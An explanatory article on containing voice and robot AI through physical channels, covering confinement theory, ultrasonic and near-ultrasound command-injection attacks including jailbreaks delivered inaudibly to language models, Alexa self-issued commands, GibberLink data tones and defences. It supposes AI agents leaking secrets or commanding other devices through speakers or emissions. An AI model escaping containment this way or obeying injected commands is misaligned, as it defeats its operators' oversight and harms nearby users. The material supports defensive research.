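# Physical side channels and the containment of voice and robot AI

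## The confinement problem for machines that can hear, speak and move

Containment, in AI safety, means keeping an AI system's effects and communications within limits that its operators have set. Operators mostly do this in software, by running the system in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. For the most sensitive work they add an air gap, which means the computer has no network connection to the outside. Voice assistants and robots complicate containment because they contain transducers, parts such as speakers, microphones and motors that turn electrical signals into physical ones or the reverse. Transducers connect the machine to people and other machines in the same room, even without a network.

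The problem predates voice and robot AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. Existing protection systems could stop the service from reading anything the customer had not granted it, but the service might still pass the granted data to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the "confinement problem".

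Lampson listed several ways a service can leak data. It can store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can also encode a little in the bill, since the owner must get a copy, and even a bill in a tightly restricted form leaves room for a few bits. Two programs that cannot write to each other can still pass a stream of ones and zeros if both can detect whether a shared file is open. Finally, the service can vary how much it computes and uses the disk, and another program running at the same time can detect the change in speed. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that information theory supplies encodings that get the message through however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

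Total isolation, in which the program calls nothing else, would solve the problem but make most programs useless. Lampson's practical alternative was to let the customer determine what goes into each channel that could leak data ("masking") and have the operating system's supervisor enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. Where enforcement would use too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. These measures require a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every one in a system of even moderate complexity. A speaker or a motor makes the list harder to complete because sounds such as a motor's hum are not specified in any code, unlike the storage that an operating system provides.

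### Covert channels and side channels

Lampson used "covert channels" only for paths not intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the machine. The current US government definition, in NIST's glossary entry *covert channel*, specifies two cooperating parties who break the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights. For physical devices, the relevant sense is a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information, as when two bridge partners cough to tell each other about their cards.

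A side channel is a physical by-product of a device's operation from which an observer learns something without the device's cooperation. A neighbour who hears your shower through the wall and concludes that you are awake is using a side channel. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* concerns cryptographic equipment and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. Ordinary computers have the same by-products.

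The same physical effect can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. A processor's faint radio emission is a side channel when an eavesdropper only listens to it. It becomes a covert channel if a program inside the computer arranges its work to shape the emission. The difference is important for containment because an agent (an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions) could in principle be that program.

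Channels also differ in direction. An inbound channel carries information or commands to the agent or isolated machine, as when a voice on the television activates a smart speaker. An outbound channel carries information away from it, as when the smart speaker reads a calendar entry aloud and a visitor overhears.

### What AI researchers asked of a container

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) replaced Lampson's service with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. They pictured a laboratory testing such a system before anyone knows its abilities or goals, so the tests to find out whether it is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. Their first requirement for a container is that it block unintended input and output channels. The obvious one is internet access, but they also list communicating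 through radio-frequency interference, reading deleted files from a disk's free space, and storing information that survives from one test to the next.

They also hold that an air gap is not enough, mainly because disconnecting a computer reduces the number of channels but does not preserve the integrity of the test data or the test hardware. They add that an air gap is hard to build. Developers make unintended connections to get round technical problems, and an AI system could communicate with outside observers by adjusting details of its computation to change the computer's radio emissions. They note that technologies to suppress such emissions exist, but mainly in military use. TEMPEST is the government name for the standards involved.

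In their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) mention the reprogramming of non-radio hardware to act as a radio, but they put it among the "extreme strategies" of futurists, next to log files that hack their readers' brains. They worried more about ordinary software flaws. In the previous two years, critical vulnerabilities had been found in every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at. This ranking makes sense for an agent on a networked computer, which has easier ways out than radio. It is less reassuring for a machine that already has a speaker and a microphone, which can reach the outside without being reprogrammed.

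The same guidelines sort containment by how much it burdens developers. "Light" measures are convenient ones such as firewalls and virtual machines, and "medium" measures add modest overheads. "Heavy" measures include restricting the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers, or putting its data centre somewhere very inaccessible. A voice assistant can hardly work under heavy containment, because its purpose is open-ended talk with the public. Robots have the same difficulty because they need to move. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues summarise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of "boxing" as physical or informational containment that limits a system's sensors and actuators (parts, such as motors, that act on the world). They observe that isolating a system completely, for example inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks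 radio waves), means giving up its benefits.

The paper's title refers to a theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose such an algorithm existed. If a routine that certainly harms people were appended to any program, the combination would harm people exactly when the original program finishes. The algorithm could therefore also decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. The proof rules out a perfect test for harmful behaviour but not Lampson's approach, because an operator can mask a channel or cap its rate without predicting what the program will try to send.

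### Keeping facts out and keeping secrets in

In *Side-channels: input versus output*, the AI safety researcher davidad (2022) argued that operators can stop information about the outside world from reaching a sealed computation, even though they cannot fully stop information from leaking out.

The asymmetry arises because an attacker outside the computer can take physical measurements, while an attacker inside a pure mathematical function cannot. Nearly everything that happens in the machine radiates some information, which an outsider can pick up with an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor. But if a computer evaluates a deterministic function correctly, the answer depends only on the inputs. It is the same on any hardware in any building, so it cannot reveal anything about the building that the inputs don't contain.

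The argument has two conditions. First, the inputs must be uninformative about our universe. In davidad's illustration, they should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI and atoms obeyed different physics. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this standard. Second, the sandbox must exclude clocks, networking, randomness and every other source of variation between runs, and its memory should correct its own errors. According to the post, neither condition holds by default.

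Commenters disputed the second condition. One pointed out that the rounding errors in a long sum reveal how the processor's cores divided the work, which hints at the type of computer. Another raised Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a sandboxed program read data it should not see. In response, davidad said that Spectre needs a clock or a substitute for one, which a fully deterministic sandbox does not provide. The commenter doubted that real hardware could be fully deterministic, and suggested that a program might deliberately cause memory faults and use them as a timer. For accidental memory faults, davidad cited a rate of 0.2 to 20 per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. At those rates, at most 0.06 faults would be expected in the whole training run. This is a good answer to faults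 caused by cosmic rays, but davidad's answer to deliberate exploits is weaker because it relies mainly on the precedent of blockchain programs, which must already run identically everywhere.

A microphone removes both conditions. The model's input now depends on the room, and the samples arrive at a steady rate, so counting them tells the time. According to Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams*, the Gemini Live interface takes in 16,000 sound samples a second, each of 16 bits, along with one camera frame a second. The sound alone comes to 256,000 raw bits a second. Much of that is silence or noise, but it is still far more than a fraction of one memory fault in months of computing.

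Sound can also trigger actions directly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that keeps processing its input while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or invoke a tool. Developers have been able to build on the model since September 2026, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) adds that it can delegate actions to the models and tools it is paired with. An inbound channel to such a system could therefore be used to send it commands.

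A model that has read a large part of the web failed the first condition during training, as davidad's remarks on web-scale datasets make clear, so the microphone is not the only cause. A live sensor adds knowledge of the present, such as who is in the room and what they have just said.

### The path of a spoken reply

The details of the equipment matter more for outbound sound. A voice model such as GPT-Live generates a spoken answer as a list of samples, numbers that each give the height of the sound wave at one instant. A codec, the agreed scheme for coding and decoding sound, sets the number of samples per second and how they are packed. The default in OpenAI's developer guide is 24,000 samples a second, and the alternatives are 16,000 and, for telephone formats, 8,000. The developer's application unpacks the samples, queues them and, if necessary, converts them to another rate. It then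 passes them to the driver, the part of the operating system that runs the sound hardware. The hardware turns the numbers into a varying voltage, which moves the speaker and so the air.

The sounds a voice model can emit depend on how much of the audio pipeline it controls. The original ChatGPT Voice joined three models together, and the language model in the middle wrote text for a separate speech model to read out. It could choose the words but could not control the sound wave. A model that generates speech directly produces the wave itself. According to OpenAI's reference for its Realtime interface, the developer picks a built-in or custom voice. That setting determines how the model talks, but the audio format would carry a whistle as well as speech.

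An agent that can run programs on a computer with a sound card may not need the voice model to produce sound. If its sandbox lets it open the sound device, it can send its own samples to the driver at any sample rate the hardware accepts. A text-only coding agent in a permissive sandbox may be able to produce a wider range of sounds than a fluent voice model restricted to a fixed audio stream. Robot designers face the same choice about how much low-level access to give, since an agent that can only request "go to the door" has far less control over the motors than one that sets their speed from moment to moment.

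The sampling rate sets a firm limit on the frequencies an audio stream can carry. Shannon (1949) proved in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* that samples spaced 1/(2W) seconds apart completely determine a signal that contains no frequencies above W cycles a second. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, roughly one for the crest and one for the trough. With fewer, a high tone produces the same samples as some lower tone, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. A stream of 24,000 samples a second can therefore carry nothing above 12,000 cycles a second (12 kHz). The limit is 8 kHz at 16,000 samples a second, and 4 kHz on a telephone line at 8,000.

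Young people hear up to about 20 kHz. Near-ultrasound is sound at the upper edge of hearing, which most adults miss but ordinary speakers can produce. It lies well above 12 kHz, the ceiling of the 24,000-sample stream, so a voice model confined to that stream cannot encode it directly. A program that drives the sound card at 48,000 samples a second, a common hardware rate, can encode it because the ceiling is then 24 kHz. The sampling limit does not apply to the analogue parts on either side of the digital stream, which is how some inaudible commands get into microphones. It also does not block messages carried in audible speech by word choice or the length of a pause.

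### How much a channel can carry

Whether a leak matters depends on its rate. Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which information can pass reliably over a channel, and Shannon derived it for a signal in steady random noise. Engineers call the result the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency band in use, in hertz (cycles per second). S is the average power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the average power of the noise in the same band. S/N is a plain ratio, not a figure in decibels. The base-2 logarithm is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach the number in the brackets.

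If a signal in a band 2,000 hertz wide has three times the power of the noise, 1 + S/N is 4. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the capacity is 4,000 bits per second. If the noise is instead a hundred times stronger than the signal, the logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.0144, and the capacity falls to about 29 bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would still get through in nine seconds at that rate, while a one-terabyte file would need some 63 years even at the higher rate. A physical channel that is far too slow for copying a large AI model can therefore be fast enough for a password or a short instruction.

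These figures are upper bounds, which are what a defender needs. No encoding can exceed the capacity and still make errors arbitrarily rare, and real senders fall short of it because approaching it takes elaborate encoding and long delays. A defender can narrow B by fixing a low sampling rate or filtering the output, and can reduce S with distance, walls and lower volume. Masking noise raises N, and Shannon showed that for a given power, white Gaussian noise, an even hiss across the whole band, does the most damage. None of these measures reduces the capacity to zero while any signal still arrives, which is Lampson's remark about small effects in mathematical form.

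Lampson's easier alternative, bounding the capacity and accepting the remaining leakage, has since become official practice for some systems. The US government's catalogue of security controls includes one on covert channels, and the text in CSF Tools' *SC-31* requires organisations to identify possible channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. Organisations can choose storage channels, timing channels or both, but the control has no separate option for sound, radio or movement.

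## Inaudible commands, from DolphinAttack to Sirens' Whisper

Voice assistants can pick up commands that nobody in the room can hear. Researchers first showed this with ultrasound (sound above the roughly 20 kHz limit of human hearing) and later with near-ultrasound from ordinary speakers. The method relies on a physical property of microphones, so it works even if the assistant's software has no faults. This matters for containment because people nearby cannot monitor this inbound channel by listening.

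### How a microphone registers inaudible speech

The attacker shifts speech up in frequency until people cannot hear it, and the microphone's electronics shift part of it back down. A perfectly linear microphone would not do this. Its electrical output would be exactly proportional to the incoming sound, so it would contain only the frequencies that went in. Real microphones and amplifiers distort the signal slightly, especially when the sound is loud. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, approximate the relation as

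output = A × input + B × input²

Here the input is the height of the sound wave at a given instant, and A and B are constants that depend on the hardware. B would be zero in a perfectly linear device.

The squared term creates frequencies that were absent from the original sound. When two tones arrive together, one of the new frequencies is the difference between theirs. Tones at 30,000 and 31,000 hertz are inaudible, but they produce a tone at 1,000 hertz, which is within the range of speech. This tone exists only in the circuit, so people in the room hear nothing.

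Most devices filter out ultrasound before digitizing the signal, but the filter comes after the amplifier. By then the recovered speech is an ordinary low-frequency signal, so it passes through the filter and falls well within the sampling limit.

The squared term also makes the attack sensitive to distance. If the incoming wave is half as strong, the recovered speech is a quarter as strong, whereas ordinary speech would fall by half.

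To confirm the effect, Zhang and colleagues played ultrasound with no component near 2 kHz to two bare microphones, one of each common type. A 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both. They then compared recordings of the word "Hey" with the original. On a distortion scale where speech recognition usually works at scores below 8, normal playback scored 3.1 and the version recovered from ultrasound scored 7.6, just within the usable range.

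### DolphinAttack

Zhang and colleagues tested inaudible commands on 16 types of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. The devices included several iPhones, an Apple Watch, a Lenovo laptop, an Amazon Echo and an Audi Q3. The commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode, played music on the Echo and manipulated the Audi's navigation system. An attacker could use a video call to watch and listen to the room.

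The range varied from 2 to 175 cm across devices. An iPhone 4s responded from 175 cm and the Echo from 165 cm, but the Audi only from 10 cm and an iPhone 6s from 4 cm. The researchers counted a command only if the assistant got every word right, a stricter test than some commands require. The large gap between two phones that both ran Siri suggests that the hardware mattered more than the speech software. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker could have practised on one and expected the same from the other.

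Longer commands failed at lower noise levels than short ones. On an Apple Watch, "Hey Siri" worked every time against office and café noise, and 90% of the time against street noise of 75 to 85 decibels. "Turn on airplane mode" worked every time against office noise, 80% of the time against café noise and 30% against street noise.

Most of these results came from laboratory equipment, including a signal generator and a special ultrasonic speaker that produced 125 decibels at a distance of 10 cm. In a portable version, a smartphone alone could send commands to an Apple Watch from 2 cm away, and an add-on costing less than $3 extended the range to 27 cm. An attacker in 2017 therefore had to bring equipment close to the target or hide it there in advance.

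Siri's check on the speaker's voice gave only partial protection. After training Siri on one synthetic voice, the researchers tried 89 others, and 35 of them activated it. The check applied only to the wake phrase, so any voice could give the command that followed.

### Through tabletops and ordinary speakers

Later attacks removed the need for a clear path through the air and for special equipment near the target. SurfingAttack (2020) sent ultrasound through a tabletop and controlled 15 of the 17 phones in its tests. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) used near-ultrasound from ordinary speakers and affected 16 of 17 devices. Zhang and colleagues had dismissed sound just below 20 kHz because children can hear it and because they expected it to spoil the recovered speech. NUIT's sound can be part of a video, web page or app, so the attacker can be anywhere,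 and the speaker can be the target device's own. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) again used solid surfaces and activated assistants on six phones, with median success rates above 89.8%. SurfingAttack's rate was no more than 74% in the same comparison. Depending on the tabletop's material, SUAD's range was 113 to 158 cm, compared with 45 to 110 cm for SurfingAttack. Objects on the table blocked DolphinAttack but made little difference to SUAD. Thicker wood reduced SUAD's success from 84% on a 10 mm board to about 33% on a 20 mm one, even at the higher of two power levels.

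A spoken reply might still alert the owner, but owners can't depend on it. When Xia and colleagues used one device's speaker to attack another device, they kept the replies inaudible on 15 of the 17 devices. Background noise still limited the attack. From 25 cm away, NUIT's commands worked 90% of the time against office noise and 40% against café noise.

### Sirens' Whisper

All these attacks delivered short commands, usually a few words long, to assistants with a limited set of functions. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) delivered whole prompts to speech-driven language models. A prompt is the instruction or question a user gives a model, and it can be much longer and more complex than "turn on airplane mode". The researchers played near-ultrasound through consumer speakers and recorded it with a commercial microphone and two smartphones.

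Sirens' Whisper used inaudible sound to deliver jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Its experiments therefore tested both whether the words arrived intact and whether the model answered the requests.

The word error rate, roughly the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, stayed between 2.1% and 4.3% while recordings of office, park, restaurant and street noise played at 50 or 60 decibels. This accuracy is the main advance over DolphinAttack, whose recovered speech was barely clear enough for a recogniser to use. A language model can also often interpret a sentence with a wrong word in it, whereas a command to dial a number fails if one digit is wrong.

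#### What the scores measure

The study's first measure, the non-refusal score, is the share of requests that the model did not explicitly refuse. The AI model GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. Because a vague or useless reply also counts as a non-refusal, the study adds a specific-convincing score. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores the average of two marks between 0 and 1, one for how concretely it addresses the request and one for how coherent and plausible it is. The final score is the average over all requests. Suppose a model refuses one of two requests and answers the other with marks of 0.8 and 0.6. Its non-refusal score is 0.5 and its specific-convincing score is 0.35.

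Neither score measures whether an answer is correct. Fluent but wrong instructions could score highly on both, so the figures show how often the models' refusals failed but are weaker evidence of how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

#### Results on commercial models

GLM-4-Air had the highest non-refusal score of the commercial models tested, 0.94, and a specific-convincing score of 0.925. The most detailed tests used xAI's Grok-4, whose non-refusal score was 0.78 with the speaker 1 m away and 0.76 at 4 m. That is a difference of one request, from 39 to 38 of the 50 harmful requests in the test set. Distance made almost no difference between 1 m and 4 m, but the tests stopped there, so they do not show where the attack begins to fail.

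Other conditions had modest effects on Grok-4's score. It was 0.70 when the speaker stood at a right angle to the microphone. It was 0.78 with both the Hikvision microphone and the iPhone 14 Pro, but 0.68 with the Redmi Note 12. In the noise tests it was between 0.72 and 0.78, but the noise was fairly mild, at no more than 60 decibels. Zhang and colleagues had used 65 to 75 decibels to imitate a café.

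Ling and colleagues also tested two models that process audio directly, without first transcribing it. GLM-4-Voice had a non-refusal score of 0.98 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 0.58. Removing the transcription step therefore does not eliminate the vulnerability, but two models are too few to show whether it increases or reduces it.

#### The listening study

The researchers tested whether people could notice the attack by giving 32 participants aged 21 to 63 an ABX test, a standard way to check whether listeners can tell two sounds apart. Each participant heard two samples, A and B, with the same background sound, but only one contained the hidden prompt. They then heard a third sample, X, and had to say whether it matched A or B. Someone who hears no difference has to guess and will be right about half the time.

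The participants sat about 1 m from a speaker playing at roughly 70 decibels. Their average accuracy was between 0.475 and 0.525 across five backgrounds, one of them quiet. All the results in the researchers' table are consistent with guessing, which would produce results at least as far from one half with a probability of 0.516 or more. Participants also rated how alike the samples sounded, with 5 meaning indistinguishable, and the average was at least 4.92 against every background.

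The study is good evidence that most adults would not notice the attack, but weaker evidence that no one in a household would. It included no children or teenagers, who are the most likely to hear near-ultrasound. An average can also hide one or two listeners with unusually good hearing.

#### Disclosure

Ling and colleagues told the affected vendors about the attack before publishing. They released their evaluation code and recorded outputs but withheld the code that synthesises the near-ultrasound signal, so other researchers can check the reported scores without getting a working attack tool.

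### Defences and the attacks they answer

Zhang and colleagues' first proposed defense against DolphinAttack was to redesign the microphone to suppress ultrasound. They cited the iPhone 6 Plus as a phone that already resisted the attack well. It responded to an inaudible "Hey Siri" only from 2 cm away and did not carry out the inaudible command they tried.

Xia and colleagues later found the reason, which makes the iPhone 6 Plus a less attractive design to copy. Its low-gain amplifier boosts the signal relatively little, so its response stayed linear until the sound reached 115 decibels, while an iPhone X became nonlinear at 73. The low gain also made the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. In a test with a soft voice at 40 decibels, the iPhone 6 Plus recognised none of the commands from 20 cm away, while the iPhone X and XR recognised all of them from 50 cm.

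A better redesign would block the high frequencies before they reach the amplifier. Speech recognition would lose little, since the usual audio streams to voice models cannot carry those frequencies. But microphones usually come as closed chips that device owners cannot modify, as Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) explain in *METAGUARDIAN*.

Ning and colleagues' defence is a small 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the outside of the microphone. Its cavities resonate at high frequencies, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its top, and absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz. The cover needs no power or software. They tested it against DolphinAttack, NUIT and LipRead, a longer-range attack that uses an array of speakers. With the cover on, all nine devices still recognised every ordinary command, both from synthetic voices and from 20 volunteers.

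MetaGuardian looks like the most promising defense against Sirens' Whisper, because it covers near-ultrasound and stopped NUIT, another near-ultrasound attack. However, its tests predate Sirens' Whisper, took place under controlled conditions, and did not include commands sent through a tabletop. A cover may be less effective against those commands, since SurfingAttack still worked on a phone after the attack's developers had plugged the microphone opening.

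#### Detecting the attack in software

A software update would be easier to distribute than a cover. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the distortion in speech recovered from ultrasound, and it sorted all 14 test recordings correctly. The test was very small, and every recording was of the same phrase, "Hey Siri".

Xia and colleagues proposed another check for NUIT. If a microphone has recovered speech from near-ultrasound, the recording should also contain that near-ultrasound, so software can look for a match between the two. The check made no errors, but they tested it only in simulation because the assistants available to them had no open code or suitable interface.

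Ling and colleagues examined real recordings and found that two of three devices didn't preserve the evidence such a check needs. The Hikvision microphone and the iPhone 14 Pro filter out near-ultrasound before the recording reaches any software. By then the nonlinear circuit has already recovered the speech, so the filter removes the trace of the attack but not the command. Only the Redmi Note 12 kept enough near-ultrasound for the comparison, and the attack worked least well on that device.

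Differences between microphones cause errors in other detectors too. Ning and colleagues played the same attack command to several devices and measured the three sound features that LipRead's detector uses. One feature differed by about 81% between devices, and on some phones, including the iPhone 14 Pro, the detector accepted the attack as genuine speech.

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) avoids both difficulties by comparing several microphones on one device. It showed that the body of a smart speaker casts a strong acoustic shadow in ultrasound but hardly any in speech. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 69 cm and bends easily around a speaker 10 cm wide, so all the microphones receive it at a similar level. At 25 kHz the wavelength is about 1.4 cm, and the microphones facing the source receive far more sound than those behind. The recovered speech is still uneven across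 the microphones after the filter has removed the ultrasound.

The method also estimates the attacker's direction, with at least 97.89% accuracy. In the hardest evasion test, overall detection accuracy fell to 91.1%. The researchers built their own microphone arrays because phones generally do not let apps record from each microphone separately. For the same reason, the manufacturer would have to build the check into a phone. They tested frequencies from 25 to 40 kHz, above the band that NUIT and Sirens' Whisper use. Near-ultrasound has a wavelength of about 2 cm, still short compared with a smart speaker, so the principle should carry over, but the accuracy figures may not.

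#### Jamming the command

Liu and colleagues developed SUAD Defense alongside their attack. It continuously plays quiet near-ultrasound through the phone's speaker. An inaudible command mixes with this sound in the microphone's nonlinear circuit, which garbles the recovered speech. When there is only ordinary speech, the added sound remains a faint high-pitched noise that the recogniser ignores. Normal voice commands still activated the assistants with the defence running.

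Unlike detection, this blocks the command without switching the assistant off. But the evidence covers attempts to activate an assistant, and a voice model that listens throughout a conversation may not need an activation phrase. The constant sound is another drawback. Zhang, Ji and colleagues objected to earlier defences that emit ultrasound constantly, citing reports of headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and the effect on cats and dogs. An operator who monitors a device for unexpected high-frequency output would also have to make an exception for the defence.

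The table gives the main test results for each defence.

| Defence | Tested by | Attack it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gain microphone (iPhone 6 Plus) | Xia and colleagues | NUIT | Attack failed |
| MetaGuardian | Ning and colleagues | DolphinAttack, LipRead and NUIT | Blocked all attempts at the attacks' published ranges and over 93% from 0.5 m |
| Matching speech to near-ultrasound | Xia and colleagues | NUIT | No errors in simulation |
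| EarArray | Zhang and colleagues | DolphinAttack | 99% accuracy in telling inaudible commands from audible ones |
| SUAD Defense | Liu and colleagues | SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack | Blocked over 98% of attempts from 50 cm |

#### Resistance in the model

Sirens' Whisper also depended on the model accepting the words it received. In one comparison, Ling and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompts, and Grok-4's non-refusal score fell from 0.78 to 0.178. A model that resists injected instructions, meaning instructions that someone other than its user or operator has slipped into its input, is therefore a defence. It works the same way whether the words come through the air, through a table or from a video.

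Refusing harmful requests is only part of this resistance. An instruction to send a message or open a door is harmless when it comes from the owner, so a model cannot reject it on its content alone. The model has to consider who might be speaking, and it needs rules for confirming spoken commands before it takes consequential actions. Ling and colleagues did not test such everyday commands, although they expect the same channel to carry them.

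They mention two existing ways to protect the model: a second model that screens inputs for malicious content, and authentication that lets the model recognise instructions from an approved source. They describe both as part of a continuing arms race with jailbreaks. Screening is likely to be weaker against an ordinary command in the wrong voice, because the text contains nothing suspicious. Authentication addresses that case more directly, but it is awkward for a device meant to respond when someone speaks.

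## Agents whose speakers reach other machines

*BarrierBypass* (2023) mentions that television advertisements have accidentally set off voice assistants because they contained the right words. An AI agent with a speaker can say those words too, which makes its voice an outbound channel to every voice-controlled device within earshot. Ordinary speech does not have to exploit the microphone, as DolphinAttack and Sirens' Whisper do, but anyone in the room can hear it.

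### Alexa versus Alexa

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the Alexa assistant, would carry out commands played through its own speaker. A nearby attacker could play the commands from a phone or laptop connected over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds to connect the first time and needed no PIN. An attacker elsewhere could play them over an internet radio station, but the owner first had to open a malicious "skill" (an Alexa app) that tuned the Echo to that station.

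The attack worked because the Echo only lowered the volume when it recognised its wake word during playback, so the microphone still picked up the rest of the command. A third route, through sound clips in a skill's replies, failed because the Echo paused those clips at the wake word. Pausing all playback would presumably have blocked most of the other commands too.

The researchers played seven commands in ten synthetic voices to an Echo Dot at half volume. With the best voice, the Echo answered "What time is it?" more than 90% of the time wherever it stood. "Turn off the light" worked at most 40% of the time when the Echo stood on an open surface, but more than 80% of the time when nearby objects reflected the sound back to the microphone. Dialling a full phone number never worked, because the volume dropped before the command ended.

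A second flaw stopped the Echo from turning the volume down during Bluetooth playback. With this flaw, the same voice could make the Echo dial the number more than 90% of the time when the device was among nearby objects, but no more than 40% of the time when it was next to a wall. The paper's headline success rate of 99% applies to the position among objects, and the average elsewhere was above 50%. However, 10 of the 18 Echo owners in the researchers' survey kept their device in a similar position among objects.

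Using their own accounts and the second flaw, Esposito and colleagues then tried commands with real consequences:

| Action | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Turning off lights | 14 of 15 |
| Calling a phone number | 11 of 15 |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 |
| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5, once the wrong item |

A call to an attacker's phone would let the attacker listen to the room. Alexa asked for confirmation before some of these actions but accepted a recorded "yes". Spoken confirmation is a poor safeguard if the loudspeaker that played the command can also play the confirmation.

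The researchers also used a skill that impersonated Alexa and passed on the real Alexa's answers after a delay. In three homes, it captured all 41 requests the participants made. All six participants noticed the slow replies, but only one was worried enough to restart the device.

The attack's main limit was that people could hear it. Everyone in the same room heard the commands, as did most people in the next room with the door closed. Nobody further away could make them out. An attacker would therefore have to wait until the owner was out, asleep or at the other end of the house.

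### What Amazon fixed

The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021. Amazon rated them medium severity, while NIST later scored the self-issued commands 9.8 out of 10, or critical. That score is for an attack that works over a network and needs no action by the owner. Neither route fits that description, since the radio station needed the owner to open a skill and Bluetooth needed the attacker to be nearby. Amazon's rating is therefore more defensible than the gap between the two ratings suggests.

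Esposito (2023) reported in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* that between December 2021 and January 2022 Amazon closed the radio route and a loophole that let a malicious skill run silently for over an hour. Amazon also told Threatpost that it monitors live skills for malicious behaviour. Esposito called the fixes partial and listed none for Bluetooth. Tom's Guide reported in *Amazon Echo security loophole exploited to make them hack themselves* that Amazon had also removed a skill feature the Bluetooth attack relied on, but the Bluetooth route in the original paper needed no skill.

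The public record of the flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-25809*, lists no solution or workaround from Amazon. This is only weak evidence that a current Echo still obeys commands sent to it over Bluetooth, because a company can fix a device without updating the record. Other assistants may be harder to fool. HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* describes an informal test of similar tricks on Google's speakers, which succeeded only in turning lights on and off.

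As one countermeasure, Esposito and colleagues proposed that the device ignore any wake word in its own playback. Newer assistants weaken this defense. According to PPC Land's *Amazon unveils Alexa with natural conversation capabilities*, users of Alexa+, the 2025 version based on generative AI, do not have to repeat the wake word during a conversation, so once a conversation is open, the playback may contain no wake word to ignore.

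For the thesis, Esposito built a detector that compares what a device is playing with what its microphone records. Esposito designed it to accept synthetic voices from other sources, because some disabled people use speech synthesisers to control their devices. The detector was 97% accurate on its original test data. In new conditions it accepted 90% of genuine commands but caught only 40% to 70% of self-issued ones, and it did worst when the playback volume changed. These tests were small, with at most ten self-issued commands in each.

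Even a perfect version of this defense would not protect an Echo from an AI agent on another device. The Echo can compare the recording only with its own playback, because it has no copy of what the other speaker is playing.

### GibberLink

In February 2025 the software engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated two voice agents that switched from English to audible data tones during a phone call. They built GibberLink at a London hackathon run by the speech company ElevenLabs.

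ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* explains that the developers told one agent to find a hotel room for a wedding and the other to act as the hotel's booking system. They also told both to switch to tones if they believed the other party was an AI agent, but did not tell them that it was. In the video, the customer's agent announces that it is an AI, and the hotel's agent proposes the switch. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a Q&A in which Starkov denied that the demonstration was staged. The agents apparently chose their own sentences, but the developers wrote the scenario and the rule for switching.

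The tones came from ggwave, an existing open-source program by Georgi Gerganov that sends data as sound. When an agent made the switch, its software ended the ElevenLabs call and started ggwave. The same language model continued the conversation in text, which ggwave turned into tones. Restricting what a voice model can sing or whistle would not have prevented this, because the agents played the tones through a separate tool.

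#### How fast the tones are

Luke Harries of ElevenLabs called the protocol "80% more efficient" but did not say what the percentage measured. The documentation for ggwave gives a rate of 8 to 16 bytes a second, or 64 to 128 bits. A person speaking English at 150 words a minute says about 15 characters a second, so the tones carry text no faster than ordinary speech. Starkov emphasised the saving from not having to generate human-like speech. The rate is more than adequate for sending secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key would take between two and four seconds.

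The tones also work over phone lines, according to ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink*. A sampling rate low enough to keep near-ultrasound out of an audio stream would not block these tones.

#### Whether it was a secret language

Listeners could hear the exchange but couldn't follow it, because the tones encoded data rather than speech sounds. Both devices displayed the messages as text, and anyone could also decode the conversation by playing the video to ggwave's public web demo.

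The agents did not invent a language of their own, and Starkov pointed out that dial-up modems had used similar methods since the 1980s. The press coverage gave a different impression. TechRadar's *Two AI chatbots speaking to each other in their own special language* is typical, and ElevenLabs itself has promoted the project as "AI's secret language".

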